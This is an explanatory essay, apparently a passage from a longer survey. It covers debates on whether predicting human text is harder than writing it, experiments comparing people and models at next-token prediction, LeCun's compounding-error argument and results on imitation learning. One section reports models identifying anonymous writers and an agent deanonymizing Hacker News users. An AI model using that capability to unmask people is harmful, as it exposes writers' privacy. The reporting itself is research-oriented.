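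An unsupported claim in a model's own reasoning can also change what the model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted agents as they chose moves on a grid and added a sentence saying that a second look showed another move to be correct, although the agents had not taken a second look. In the cases analysed, the preferred move changed every time if its original probability was below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time if it was 95 percent or more. A comparison with neutral sentences of similar form showed that the claim mattered more than the extra text. The experiment didn't attribute the same sentence to an outside source, so it can't show whether the agents gave their own words special weight.

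*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that markers of uncertainty also affect what models write next when researchers insert them, although the confidence models state while solving a problem rarely reflects their errors.

A model that discounted everything in its own turn could still encounter its own inventions in a retrieved document or a message from another copy of itself, where they would be labelled as coming from outside. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are especially likely to repeat their characteristic errors when an external source contains them, because a claim is more persuasive if the model already gives it some probability. Two copies of a model that make the same mistake for the same reason provide little more evidence than one, but a rule based only on whose turn the text appears in would count them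 as independent.

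## Whether predicting a writer is harder than being one, from 2022

Authors often know things that a model predicting their words has to work out or guess. Since 2022, writers on AI have debated whether this makes predicting an author harder than being one, and what that would imply for models trained to predict.

### Simulators and predictors

The pseudonymous writer janus published the essay *Simulators* in September 2022. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, continues a text by the rules of language and genre, much as the laws of physics determine how events continue. The characters in the text may have goals, but the model need not share them. In janus's view, this made GPT different from the systems that early theorists of AI safety had expected, which were agents with goals, genies that carry out orders, or oracles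 that answer questions. In one story from the essay, a user got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would reply. The model was completing a text both times, but only the second text called for an intelligent answer.

janus also discussed behavioural cloning and thought the term too narrow, because it suggests a copy of one demonstrator. Most prompts that lead to coherent text never occurred in the training data. In janus's view, the model has cloned the rules by which texts develop, so it can also continue texts that no author began.

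In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early theorists of AI safety, argued that predicting internet text can require more intelligence than even the smartest person who wrote any of it had. His reason was that a predictor often has to work out information the author already had.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suggested that people use "GPT" for two things, and that "simulator" is the right word for one of them. This fits janus's definition, in which the network by itself only predicts, and a simulation begins when a program uses it repeatedly to generate text.

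### What the author had

Yudkowsky argued through examples, such as a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Suppose the writer of one line picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them to get 8,633. A reader who sees only 8,633 has to find the factors to predict the rest of the line, and testing one prime after another takes 24 divisions. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them. The writer avoids this problem by starting with the factors. If the page also printed them first, predicting the rest of the line would take only multiplication.

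His next example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string and is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Some pages print a hash followed by the original text, called the plaintext. The author computed the hash from the plaintext, but the predictor is given the hash first and has to reverse the function, in practice by trying possible plaintexts until one matches.

Yudkowsky compared this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one program learns to produce examples that another can't tell from real ones. A GAN could pick a plaintext, hash it and print a convincing pair. He concluded that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one. Paul Christiano replied that if a GAN has to continue a given text in a human-looking way, its task is even harder than next-token prediction. Given the hash, only the right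 plaintext would be convincing. The difficulty therefore comes from having to start with the author's result, and it affects imitators as much as predictors. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, pointed out that ordinary writing also often gives the outcome before the events that led to it.

A scientist writing the results section of a paper has the measurements, and a news reporter knows what happened that day, though perhaps nobody could have predicted it.

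A person can make a mistake without knowing why, but a predictor would have to know the person well enough to tell which mistake comes next. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress who plays someone so accurately that she makes their mistakes, without being as error-prone herself.

An author may also spend an hour writing a rap battle, while a model has to predict each token after a fixed number of processing layers. Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-4 had about 200 of these serial steps. Since 2024, researchers have tried to give models more time to think during training.

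Yudkowsky's last example is a person who is asked for random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". The speaker only had to make something up. He imagined a mind that had heard the first three words, had perhaps read the speaker's entire social media history, and gave "mongo" a probability of 20 percent.

More computing power would help in some of these cases much more than in others.

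| Text to predict | What the author had | What unlimited computation could recover from the preceding text |
|---|---|---|
| A product, then its prime factors | The factors | Both factors |
| A hash, then its plaintext | The plaintext | The plaintext, if only one plausible text fits |
| A results section | The measurements | What existing knowledge implies, but no real surprises |
| A mistake | A habit or a momentary lapse | The habit, if earlier text reveals it |
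| A carefully drafted text | Time, notes and sources | Much of the reasoning, but not the contents of the notes |
| An invented word | A free choice | Any regularity in how the speaker invents words |

In the first two rows, the text determines the answer, but the predictor can't compute it. The results section is hard to predict mostly because the predictor lacks information, as with the chemist's melting point.

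### Room above human level

In his post, Yudkowsky makes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that log loss still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability. The second is that reaching the lowest possible loss would take superhuman ability. The third, and boldest, is that trained models will therefore think differently from people.

The list of prime products shows that no human could reach the lowest possible loss. A commenter called BabyBeluga reported talking with skilled Google engineers who believed that even enormous networks could not exceed human intelligence, because people wrote the internet. The engineers recognised their mistake when they were given the hash example.

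One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, leaves room for performance above human level. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had intended this reading. On that reading, the argument corrects a common error, but it doesn't show that predicting text is unusually demanding.

A later reviewer on LessWrong asked whether the post was a motte and bailey, an argument that advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. According to the reviewer, the post concludes that GPTs are predictors and not imitators, but its arguments show only that they are trained on a prediction task. The post also calls that task harder than being a human, but its examples show only that being human is not enough to solve it. The reviewer considered the stronger claim false because being human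 has no fixed top score either, since more intelligent people predict better and achieve more of their goals.

The longest critical reply came from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, who posted it on the Alignment Forum and copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 April 2023. Kulveit agreed that the difficulty of predicting internet text is not capped at human level. He objected to the comparison with being human, because human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input. Doing this without limit would require understanding everything understandable in the observable universe. He gave the example of a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which requires a brain to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions.

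Another participant suggested that the disagreement shrinks once each task has a required standard of performance. Predicting signals from the retina well enough to live as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly. But Christiano thought that matching GPT-4's loss on text was probably much easier than matching a person's performance at the human task.

One defender of the post argued that Yudkowsky's point was about the slope of the loss at human ability, where further improvement would still lower the loss, and that critics were wrongly focusing on the unreachable minimum. One critic accepted that the slope isn't zero there but maintained that the comparison between tasks was invalid.

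Christiano illustrated how little the minimum loss can matter with a version of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time, which takes no special ability. Judging what training will produce therefore requires asking how much each possible improvement would lower the loss.

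### What a cracked hash is worth

Suppose that once in every billion tokens, the corpus contains a hash followed by a 60-bit plaintext, meaning one of 2⁶⁰ equally likely strings. A model that can't reverse the hash loses 60 bits on each plaintext, while a model that can reverse it loses almost nothing. Averaged over the corpus, the difference is

60 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000006 bits per token.

The table compares this with two more ordinary improvements. Its last row uses perplexities from *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), measured on the Pile, a large text collection. GPT-Neo-1.3B had a perplexity of 17.8 and the larger GPT-J had 12.5, which correspond to 4.16 and 3.64 bits per token.

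| Improvement | Saving in bits per token |
|---|---|
| Reversing one 60-bit hash per billion tokens | 0.00000006 |
| Predicting each comma better by 0.01 bits, if one token in 20 is a comma | 0.0005 |
| Going from 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters | about 0.5 |

A barely noticeable improvement with commas reduces prediction error more than 8,000 times as much as cracking the hash. Kulveit made the same point more generally, arguing that models and people both have limited resources, so they learn whatever reduces error with the least effort. He added that people would also gain from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but that we can learn little about human minds from this.

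Reversing a hash is also a poor example of the gradual incentive that Yudkowsky's defender had in mind. Training changes a network in small steps, and each step should lower the loss a little. A half-correct method for reversing a good hash function gives no better guess than no method at all, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss. Factoring is a slightly better example because a model could start with small numbers. Most of the realistic incentive comes from ordinary text, where knowing a little more about chemistry or an author's habits makes the next token a little more predictable.

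The loss also gives equal weight to tokens that readers hardly notice. A commenter called Ward A gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing a model would check whether it names the country, but its predictions of "rainy" and "capital" count just as much in training. A model can therefore become much better than people at next-token prediction without improving as much on the answers people care about.

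Some of an author's choices are noise that no predictor can remove. If a speaker picks an invented word from a million equally likely strings, a predictor that gives each string the same chance has a loss of 19.9 bits on that word. Yudkowsky's imagined mind, which gives "mongo" a 20 percent chance, has a loss of 2.3 bits. It can achieve that 17.6-bit reduction only if something in the speaker's past makes the word more likely. If the speaker rolled dice, every predictor's average loss is at least 19.9 bits, however intelligent it is.

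Kulveit divided human errors in the same way. A writer who always misspells "receive" makes a systematic error, which a model can predict from earlier examples. A slip of the finger is mostly random, so predicting exactly which slip comes next would be nearly impossible. He thought the simplest way to predict a systematic error was often to reproduce the process that causes it. A model may therefore have to reproduce the writer's thinking, at least while it predicts the error.

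The usefulness of superhuman prediction also depends on what the demonstrators do with their abilities. A commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained only on human chess games. It would use its abilities to predict what Magnus Carlsen would play, and would lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Log loss rewards finding a better move only if that helps predict the move actually played. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether imitation limits playing strength in this way.

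### People at the model's own game

Shlegeris and colleagues asked sixty participants to predict successive tokens in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After each guess, a website revealed the correct token, much as Shannon's experimenter had done with letters. Across 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same passages, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every participant.

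Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores stayed between 26 and 32 percent. Part of the gap came from the unfamiliar way models divide text into tokens. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, about 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. It may also have shrunk because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

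Like Shannon's game, this one recorded guesses, not probabilities, and nobody can give probabilities for all 50,000 possible tokens. The researchers therefore ran a second game in which 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one from the author and one from a small GPT-2 model, and judged how likely one was relative to the other. These comparisons can be converted into probabilities. If a player considers one rival token twice as likely as the true one, another equally likely and all the rest negligible, the true token has a probability of 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 25 percent.

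People did worse than the small GPT-2 on this measure too. The estimate is rough because players could choose from only eleven probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand. The measure also penalises overconfidence heavily, so part of the result may reflect poor calibration rather than poor knowledge of language.

Earlier comparisons had given conflicting answers. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12, well below GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study that asked people to rate how human a sentence looked, fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extended it far beyond the data. Their results agreed better with a 2022 study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which a group of 50 people predicted 28 percent of the words in a podcast transcript, compared with 36 percent for GPT-2.

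These results are good evidence that a model can keep lowering its loss after it predicts text better than humans do. GPT-Neo-125M was already better than every player, but GPT-J, with almost 50 times as many parameters, got 58 percent of its top guesses right on the Pile, compared with the smaller model's 48 percent.

The language models that predicted the next token better than people were still worse writers. Shlegeris and colleagues explained that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs to know how likely all the plausible ones are, including differences that don't affect whether the text makes sense. A person can therefore write well without being able to predict another writer well. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better partly because they have more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may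 still be poor at planning.

### Not knowing who is writing

Yudkowsky thought that working out exactly who is speaking was a large part of the predictor's burden, and harder than saying "mongo". The cost of starting without that knowledge has a simple upper limit. Suppose there are N equally likely authors and the predictor has an accurate model of each. Let pₐ(x) be the probability that author *a* writes the whole document *x*. The predictor gives *x* the average of these probabilities:

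p(x) = (1/N) Σ pₐ(x) ≥ (1/N) p_b(x),

where *b* is the true author. The inequality holds because the sum includes *b*'s own term and none of the others is negative. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−log₂ p(x) ≤ −log₂ p_b(x) + log₂ N.

The left side is the predictor's total loss on the document, and the first term on the right is the loss it would have had if it had known the author beforehand. For a billion authors, log₂ N is 29.9, so not knowing who is writing adds at most about 30 bits to the total loss, however long the document is.

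| Length of document | Most that not knowing the author can add |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.30 bits per token |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.030 bits per token |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0030 bits per token |

The predictor gets this result by updating the weight it gives each author as it reads, as in the Canberra example. A predictor that never updated could do much worse. If knowing an author's style saves 0.05 bits per token, ignoring it over 10,000 tokens adds 500 bits to the total loss, while learning it along the way adds at most 30. Averaged over the document, that saving of 0.05 bits per token is more than 800,000 times the saving from cracking the hash. Training therefore pushes a model much more strongly towards recognising kinds of author than towards breaking codes.

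The limit applies only if the predictor can model every author, and doing that is most of the difficulty. A network can't store a billion separate models, and many people have written too little to learn from. Nor can the predictor tell from an author's habits what they knew on a particular day. If each of the billion authors could have been in any of a million equally likely states of knowledge, the limit would rise to 49.8 bits, and the predictor would need a model of every combination of author and state. The calculation also leaves out computation. Computing the average could be far beyond any real machine, so Yudkowsky may be right that the inference is hard, even though not knowing the author at the start adds little to the predictor's loss.

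### Naming the author

Some models can now name authors from short passages. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave unpublished writing to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) reports that the model identified her from her high school writing and from genres in which she had never published. One passage came from a political column, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). In case the model had access to her account details, Piper had a friend repeat the test on another computer, with the same result.

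Picking out one of a billion equally likely authors with even odds takes about 30 bits of evidence, or 0.24 bits per word from a 125-word passage. A word carries much more information than that, and the real requirement was lower because a well-known journalist is a much likelier guess than a random person.

Other writers got similar results. Stevens, who calls himself a very minor internet personality, found in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that the model reliably identified him in a private chat with his name and custom instructions removed. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) describes a test by the columnist Megan McArdle, in which Claude needed 1,132 words from an unpublished novel to identify her, but fewer from a eulogy for her mother.

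Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that other models did less well, and that Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names. One would expect this failure if the model can recognise only authors it has learned to model. Semafor's Tom Chivers also repeated the finding, but he used part of his 2019 book, which the model may have seen in training. All these tests involved a few writers who chose their own passages, so they show that identification is possible but not how often it succeeds.

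Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured success rates on larger groups. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removing names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 (67 percent) correctly, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right.

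In a larger test, the system matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles from a fixed set of candidates. When only one match in a hundred could be wrong, it found 45.1 percent of the true matches, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method. Searching for similar profiles found only 4.4 percent by itself, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the best candidates.

The Hacker News agent worked mainly from facts about people's lives, such as their jobs and interests, and could look things up, so it used a different skill from recognising a style in 125 words. People who link their own accounts are also easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues did not attribute the results to superhuman abilities. A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but might need hours for a search the agent completed in minutes for one to four dollars.

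Earlier work had shown that language models can infer personal attributes from forum posts. Together with the tests of style, this makes it plausible that predicting text has taught models a lot about authors. But none of these experiments shows that a model uses an author's identity when it predicts the next token, because they tested post-trained assistants that were explicitly asked who had written something.

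### Whether good predictors think unlike people

Yudkowsky inferred that models trained to predict human text would be unlikely to think as humans do, because that task is different from being human and harder. He pointed out that someone who predicts how a flint axe will chip doesn't do so by behaving like flint. Kulveit replied that the difficulty of the task doesn't settle whether a model thinks like a human, because what it learns also depends on its data, architecture and limits. These could lead it either to think as a person would or to predict the person's words in a very inhuman way.

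Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that models are best thought of as predictors and would eventually become much smarter than people if prediction kept improving. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write, or *via* predicting it. His test is to have a model forecast a news event both by giving the outcome directly and by predicting the words of a person who reasons about it step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people.

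Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, since models also learn things from text that people don't know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* offers some support for the value of copied steps, citing work from 2023 arguing that some tasks with several stages are unlearnable from the answers alone but become learnable when the training text includes each stage. Christiano thought the copied steps would hardly matter in the limit of perfect prediction, but he expected AI to transform society well before that.

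Psychologists have compared language models with human readers using cloze tests, in which people see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. The share of people who give a word is taken as its probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares these answers with predictions from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Larger models matched the human answers better.

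People slow down at words they don't expect, so a model whose predictions matched theirs should also predict where they slow down. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reviews several studies in which larger models predicted text better but human reading times worse. For example, a large model may easily predict a rare name that slows most readers.

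Model probabilities nevertheless predict reading effort better than cloze answers do. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found evidence for three reasons: models make finer distinctions than a limited number of participants can, they separate words with similar meanings, and they give accurate probabilities to rare words. With 100 participants, for example, a word that one person in 500 would choose usually looks the same as one that nobody would. They therefore cautioned that the models' advantage might not mean that people predict as models do, and called for experiments on whether human prediction is as sensitive to fine distinctions.

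The cloze and reading results concern what models predict, not how they predict it, and the people in these studies were readers rather than authors. The results are still evidence against any simple rule that better prediction makes a model either more or less humanlike.

Scott Alexander later took up a slightly different form of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, responding to people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors. He cites predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience on which the brain learns by predicting what the senses will report next. A child might learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who adds numbers is doing arithmetic without thinking about predictions. Alexander argues that next-token prediction likewise shaped language models but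 isn't what they think about.

Alexander and Yudkowsky both reject the idea that a predictor must be simple, but Alexander uses the parallel with the brain to make models seem less alien. He acknowledges that the parallel is incomplete. Predictive coding is a theory of how brains learn, and a child also acts on the world and sees the results.

Alexander's main example comes from Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Whoever produced the page ended each line by looking at the margin or leaving the job to software, without counting characters. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents character counts as positions along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curve.

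On this small task, the model predicts authors by a method they didn't use, as Yudkowsky expected. But Alexander also cites research on cells that help people track their location. The activity of these cells forms a similarly strange geometric shape, which people know nothing about as they find their way around a room. An unfamiliar mechanism inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model thinks differently from people, unless researchers can compare the mechanism with what the brain does on the same task.

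## Whether errors must grow with length, from 2023

A model that predicts authors better than people do still makes mistakes, and a longer text gives it more chances to make one. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this dooms every language model that writes one token at a time. He presented the argument on 24 March of that year at a public debate, NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*

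### LeCun's argument

Picture every possible text as a path through a tree that has a branch for each possible next token. Only some of the paths are correct answers, and they form a much smaller tree inside the large one. Let e be the probability that a token takes the model out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.001, the chance of being correct is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 percent for 10,000. LeCun (2023) showed the formula in a lecture at MIT that July. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, repeated it at Harvard and said that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he concedes that training can make e smaller. A model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much before its chance of being correct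 falls to the same level, but that chance still falls towards zero.

LeCun's redesign would separate thinking from writing. The system would first form an abstract representation of the whole answer, improve it against a measure of how well it fits the question, and only then turn it into words.

### What the formula assumes

LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025, when he gave the argument again at New York University, his slide included that assumption (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

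The formula can hold even if errors are not independent. If e is the error rate after a beginning with no mistakes, the formula gives the chance of a text with no mistakes, whatever happens after a first mistake. It does require e to stay the same throughout and every mistake to be permanent.

Error rates differ between questions, so an average error rate can make long answers look much less reliable than they are. Suppose a model never errs on half of its questions and errs at a rate of 0.002 per token on the other half, for an average of 0.001. It gets 57 percent of its 1,000-token answers right and 50 percent of its 10,000-token answers. If it erred at a rate of 0.001 per token on every question, those figures would be 37 percent and 0.005 percent.

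The effect of recovery is larger still. Suppose that the model leaves the right path with probability 0.001 per token, and that once off the path it returns with probability 0.1 per token. In the long run, departures and returns balance. If x is the share of the time that the model spends off the path, then

0.001 × (1 − x) = 0.1 × x,

and x is about 0.0099, or 1 percent.

| Tokens written | On the right path if no mistake can be undone | On the right path if the model can return |
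|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.0% |

The model first leaves the path equally early in both columns. Recovery helps when a mistake does no lasting damage, for example when a model notices a wrong line in a calculation and redoes it before answering. It doesn't help if the mistake was a command that deleted the user's files.

Most real tasks probably allow some mistakes to be undone and not others. If one mistake in a hundred is permanent, the model above makes permanent mistakes at a rate of 0.00001 per token. It has a 90 percent chance of avoiding them for 10,000 tokens and a 37 percent chance for 100,000. LeCun's formula still applies, but e is now the rate of permanent mistakes, and nobody can calculate that rate from a model's ordinary error rate.

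Lex Fridman, the interviewer, suggested that a model might return to the truth after an error, since true statements are common in its training data. LeCun disagreed, saying that developers can train a model on the questions that most people ask, perhaps 80 percent of them, but that training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. He said that a string of random characters, or a few words swapped into another language, could make a model produce nonsense.

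This is the old objection to cloning, that a learner has no examples of what to do in unfamiliar situations. But LeCun's evidence concerns strange prompts from users, and a model's own mistakes usually look much more like ordinary text. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the rest as an empirical question. He proposes testing whether a formula that allows for recovery from errors fits the results better than (1 − e)^n in systems where a program checks the model's output.

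### Improbable text can still be true

Another version of the argument uses probability instead of correctness. If a model's probabilities differ at all from the authors', then the longer its text gets, the less it resembles something the authors would have written. With each token, the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under the model and its probability under the authors grows on average by the KL divergence from model to authors.

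Suppose that a model's only fault is to write a comma at 6 percent of positions, independently of the context, while authors do so at 5 percent. The divergence is

0.06 log₂(0.06/0.05) + 0.94 log₂(0.94/0.95) = 0.0014 bits per token.

Over 10,000 tokens this adds up to 14 bits, so a typical text from the model is about 20,000 times as probable under the model as under the authors. Over 100,000 tokens it adds up to 143 bits and the ratio has 44 digits, even though the only thing wrong with the text is a few too many commas.

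*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection in general terms. It accepts that long generated texts drift from the authors' distribution in this sense, but denies that they must therefore be incoherent or false. Small differences add up in any long sequence, whether or not they matter to a reader. To conclude that improbable text will also be wrong, one would have to show that the model's departures concern things like facts and logic, and that they make more departures of the same kind likely.

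### A failure that begins in training

LeCun's formula assumes that training has produced a model with a small e. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that training may not achieve this. It distinguishes mistakes that build up during generation, when the model reads its own output, from mistakes that teacher forcing causes by showing the model the true beginning of each answer during training. A program that checks each step and backtracks can correct the slips of a model that has learned a good plan, but it can't help a model that never learned to plan.

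Their example is a path-finding puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point without meeting, and each point has a number. The model gets a shuffled list of all the links, plus the numbers of the centre and of a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. With two short paths, the links might be 7–3, 3–12, 7–21 and 21–5. If the centre is 7 and the goal is 5, the answer is 7, 21, 5.

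The only hard step is the first one after the centre, where the model has to choose between 3 and 21. A person would start at 5 and work backwards. During training, however, the model is given 7, 21 when it has to predict 5, so it can find 5 by following the link from 21. The same trick works for every later point on a longer path, so the model learns those points quickly without learning to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

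Once the model has learned the cheat, it has only the first choice left to learn from. To get that choice right, it must combine several steps of backward search, and a method with one wrong step does no better than guessing. With C candidate operations for each of l steps, there are C^l combinations to search.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 puzzles each. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, with d paths to choose from, they found the right path about one time in d, the same rate as guessing the first step. Given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

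Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. The first had the models write the path backwards from the goal, which made every step a simple lookup, and even models without pretraining learned the task. The second replaced the answer's tokens in the input with identical placeholders, so the models had to predict the whole path from the list of links. Most models could not learn even the training puzzles this way, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new puzzles, and they learned the points nearest the goal first.

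All the errors in this task fall on one token. With five paths of four points each, a model that guesses the path gets that token right 20 percent of the time and the other three every time, an average accuracy of 80 percent per token. LeCun's formula with e = 0.2 and n = 4 gives a 41 percent chance of getting the whole path right, but the true chance is 20 percent.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that models have the same problem with stories. A novelist may decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, while a model learns to produce the resolution from the preceding pages without learning to plan for it. The paper's puzzle also forces the model to answer immediately. If the training texts had spelled out the backward search before the answer, the first step would have been easy to predict.

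### When length drops out

Foster and colleagues challenged the older view that a clone's shortfall must grow with the square of the horizon. Let n be the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward for one run, and |Π| the number of policies that the learner chooses between. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ a clone trained with log loss satisfies

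shortfall ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon does not appear in the bound. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether each demonstration has 100 steps or 100,000.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The log losses of a demonstration's steps add up to the log loss of the whole demonstration, so training picks the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. More demonstrations therefore reduce the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whether the clone or the demonstrator is in control, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. The bound then follows because even the worst outcome after that point can lower the total reward by at most R.

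LeCun's formula keeps e fixed while n grows, but under the conditions of this theorem, e shrinks as the demonstrations get longer. In the example, the clone departs from the demonstrator in at most about 1.5 percent of runs. That allows an average of 0.00015 departures per step in runs of 100 steps, but only 0.00000015 in runs of 100,000.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The learner's set of policies must contain the demonstrator.
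- The total reward for a run must have a limit that does not grow with its length. A proof that scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise meets this condition. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the horizon and so does the shortfall.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. Otherwise longer runs mean more to learn.
- Training must actually find the policy with the lowest loss.

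It also covers only runs of the length that the demonstrations had. A model that trained on short articles gets no guarantee for books.

Foster and colleagues proved a second result for demonstrators whose choices vary, as authors' choices do. The table gives the order of the shortfall, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the policy set.

| Demonstrator and learner | One limited score per run | A reward at every one of H steps |
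|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices, shared parameters | 1/n | H/n |
| Fixed choices, separate parameters for each step | H/n | H²/n |
| Varying choices, shared parameters | 1/√n | H/√n |

When the demonstrator's choices vary and each run receives one score, the number of demonstrations needed still does not depend on length, but halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations, rather than twice as many as when the choices are fixed. With fixed choices, a single different action rules a policy out, whereas with varying choices the learner has to estimate proportions, like the bias of a coin. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall constant grows with H². Foster and colleagues proved that no method does better in the worst case, even one that can question the demonstrator.

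The slow term depends on how much the demonstrator's choices affect the reward. An author's choice between "big" and "large" adds nothing if both words would score the same, but the choice between two proof strategies can add a lot. If no single choice changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount, the number of demonstrations needs to grow only in proportion to H. Much of the variety in human writing may therefore add little to the slow term.

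Asking the demonstrator for corrections can still help in special cases. For example, the demonstrator's first move may be very hard to imitate, while its response to a wrong first move is simple. A learner that can ask for corrections can learn that response from a handful of runs, without learning the first move.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks of the same design, so the learner could in principle match the demonstrator. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs were not worth more. The learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game *BeamRider*, but it grew slightly in a car-racing game.

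The fourth task, the closest to language, was to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The shortfall clearly increased with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated network, and a rough measure of the demonstrator's complexity did rise. This fits the theory, but horizon independence still failed in the one experiment that involved generating symbol sequences. If longer human texts also take more ability to write, we can learn little about them from a bound that holds for a fixed level of difficulty.

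### When the model cannot match its authors

No practical network can reproduce the distribution of all human writing. For example, if a page lists hashes before the texts they were computed from, a network would have to invert the hashes to predict the texts. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) asked what happens to the guarantee when a network cannot match its training distribution.

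They measured how far a model is from its authors by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if the two never produce the same text. With unlimited data, a good training method should pick a model whose distance is not much greater than that of the best model available:

distance of the chosen model ≤ C × distance of the best model.

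For next-token prediction with log loss, C can grow in proportion to the length H. If the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001 and texts are 1,000 tokens long, training may produce a model with a squared distance closer to 0.1, ignoring constants.

Choosing between models by log loss can favour the worse one, as an invented example shows. Suppose one text in 10,000 is in Basque and developers can choose between two models. The first matches the authors perfectly in every other language, but in Basque it gives each correct token only a thousandth of the probability it should. This adds about 10 bits of loss per token, or 10,000 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens. Averaged over all texts, the excess loss is 1 bit per text. The second model is slightly wrong in every language, with an excess loss of 0.9 bits per text. Developers who choose by log loss would pick the second, although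 the first writes perfectly in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. If texts were ten times as long, the first model's excess loss would be 10 bits per text, so they could pick a much worse rival over it.

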